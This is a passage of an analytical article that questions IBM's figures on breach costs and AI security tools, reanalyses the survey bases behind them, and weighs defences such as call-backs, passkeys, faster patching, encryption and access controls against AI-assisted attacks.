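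Hindsight could add to the difference, since a security chief whose company has just lost $20 million may hesitate to describe its use of AI as extensive. But company size could hide part of the true saving, because large companies can more easily afford the tools and also tend to have more customers to lose.

Britain doesn't fit this premise well either. IBM suggested that investment in security had helped to lower British breach costs, but only 32% of British organizations used AI and automation extensively, slightly less than the worldwide 36%. In a sample of about 50 organizations, that difference is two organizations, so Britain's use of these tools was probably about average, yet its costs fell while costs worldwide rose.

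Even if the whole $1.93 million saving per breach is real, a company has to subtract what it spends on the tools. It pays for them every year but has a large breach only occasionally. If the chance of a breach is 10% a year, the saving is worth about $193,000 a year. A company that pays $500,000 a year for the tools would lose money unless they also prevent some breaches, and IBM's study can't measure whether they do.

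A firm that monitors security for many clients could test this by turning on a new AI tool for a random half of them first. If intrusions at those clients ended sooner and did less damage than at the rest, the tool would be the likely reason.

### Half use agents to catch attackers, few to fix flaws

About half of the organizations used AI agents to hunt for, respond to and contain threats, but only 18% used them to find and manage software flaws. IBM considers this gap significant because hunting and containment start once something suspicious has happened, while fixing a flaw can keep the attacker out. Companies have less time to fix a new flaw when attackers can exploit it sooner. Verizon found that the median organization took 43 days to fix one.

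The 18% doesn't measure how well companies fix flaws, since automatic updates can do much of that work without an AI agent. Companies may also have good reasons to be careful with agents, because one that installs the wrong update can stop a factory or a payment system. IBM's emphasis on managing software flaws also doesn't match its own count of attacks. Deepfakes and phishing made up 62% of the AI-assisted attacks in the study, and better management of software flaws would have done little to stop them.

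Companies that write software have clearer evidence that AI helps. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox during a two-week project with Mozilla, the browser's maker. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

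Most companies benefit from this work only when they install the updates. Until they do, attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw, so finding flaws faster may at first give attackers more of them to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they call the period before that "fraught".

### Who plans to spend more

In May 2026, Ponemon asked the 602 organizations follow-up questions about frontier models, and 456 replied. Of these, 356 knew of recent reports about models such as Mythos. IBM announced that 85% of organizations planned to spend more on security after learning what such models can do. In the original interviews, 64% had planned to spend more after their breach.

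The 85% is almost certainly a share of the 356 organizations that were aware of the models, or about 303. If IBM's wording is accurate, it can't be a share of all 456, because that would be 388 organizations, more than were aware of the models. IBM's article on AI-powered adversaries refers to 85% of "breached organizations", which readers could take to mean all 602.

The contrast with 64% is much less striking once the bases are clear. If the 64% was a share of all 602 organizations, it represents about 385 of them, more than the 303 in the follow-up. The 303 were also only 66% of those that replied. Some of the other 100 may also have planned to spend more, but IBM didn't report their answers.

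Organizations that follow news about AI models may be more willing to spend on security. IBM could check this by publishing what the same 356 organizations said after their breaches. Both percentages also describe plans, and a company that had already decided to spend more after its breach could have said so again in May.

Companies got another reason to act in June, after the survey, when the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

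### Defences that fit the attacks

Deepfake impersonation was the most common type of AI-assisted attack in IBM's study. The best defence against it is calling the person back on a known number, which requires no AI. The evidence for this defence comes from how the frauds worked, not from a measured reduction in breaches. At Fideuram, a call to the real Carlo Messina would probably have stopped the transfers. In the American case, the alleged script included lines against talking to colleagues, which suggests that the group saw such checks as a threat.

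A call-back fails if the attacker has already changed the number in the records or taken over the phone line. The company therefore has to protect its contact list and treat a recent change of number as a warning sign.

Passkeys are the strongest defence against phishing for passwords. The employee's device creates a public key and a matching private key, and gives the website only the public one. At each login, the website sends a random message, which the device signs with the private key only if the web address matches the one where the employee registered.

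CIS reports that attackers abused login credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data. The potential gain is large, but passkeys would have stopped only some of these breaches, because credentials also include the keys that programs use to connect to each other. Experts favour the change. In comments on GitHub's stricter login rules for software publishers, published by the security training organization SANS, one wanted insurers to require strong authentication or charge customers without it much more.

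The PHP2Shell attacks show why it matters what login data a server stores. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used the flaw to reach scrambled passwords and the secrets behind a second login step at a European government body, and mentions signs that they used AI agents. If those secrets generate one-time codes, a thief can calculate valid codes without deceiving anyone. A server that uses passkeys holds only public keys, which are useless for logging in. But an attacker who controls the server may be able to take its data without logging in as an employee.

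Faster patching has the best experimental support. Xiao and colleagues compared the hours Mythos needed for each exploit with the schedule of Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, which typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Carlini and colleagues recommend turning on automatic updates wherever possible and treating security fixes as urgent. That is harder for hospitals and factories, which often can't restart their equipment whenever a patch arrives.

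Customers can't close the whole gap themselves. In the Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped, so no user could have installed them. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, but the fastest successful attack took GLM-5.3 only 12 hours.

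Backups protect against ransomware that locks files, but not against a threat to publish what the attacker stole. In IBM's study, ransomware attackers most often pressured victims by threatening their reputation (41%), followed by exploiting employee data (35%) and intellectual property (31%). Encrypting stored data can make stolen files unreadable, but only 37% of the organizations encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit. Even with encryption, an intruder who logs in as an employee can usually read whatever that employee can.

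Companies therefore also need to limit what each account can reach. After testing Mythos, AISI recommended strong access controls, regular patching, secure settings and thorough logging, according to The Decoder. AISI's practice networks had no active defenders, so its tests can't show how much an alert security team would add. But access controls work against a stolen password, a cloned voice and a $2,000 exploit, because each gives the attacker only one account or one computer to start from.
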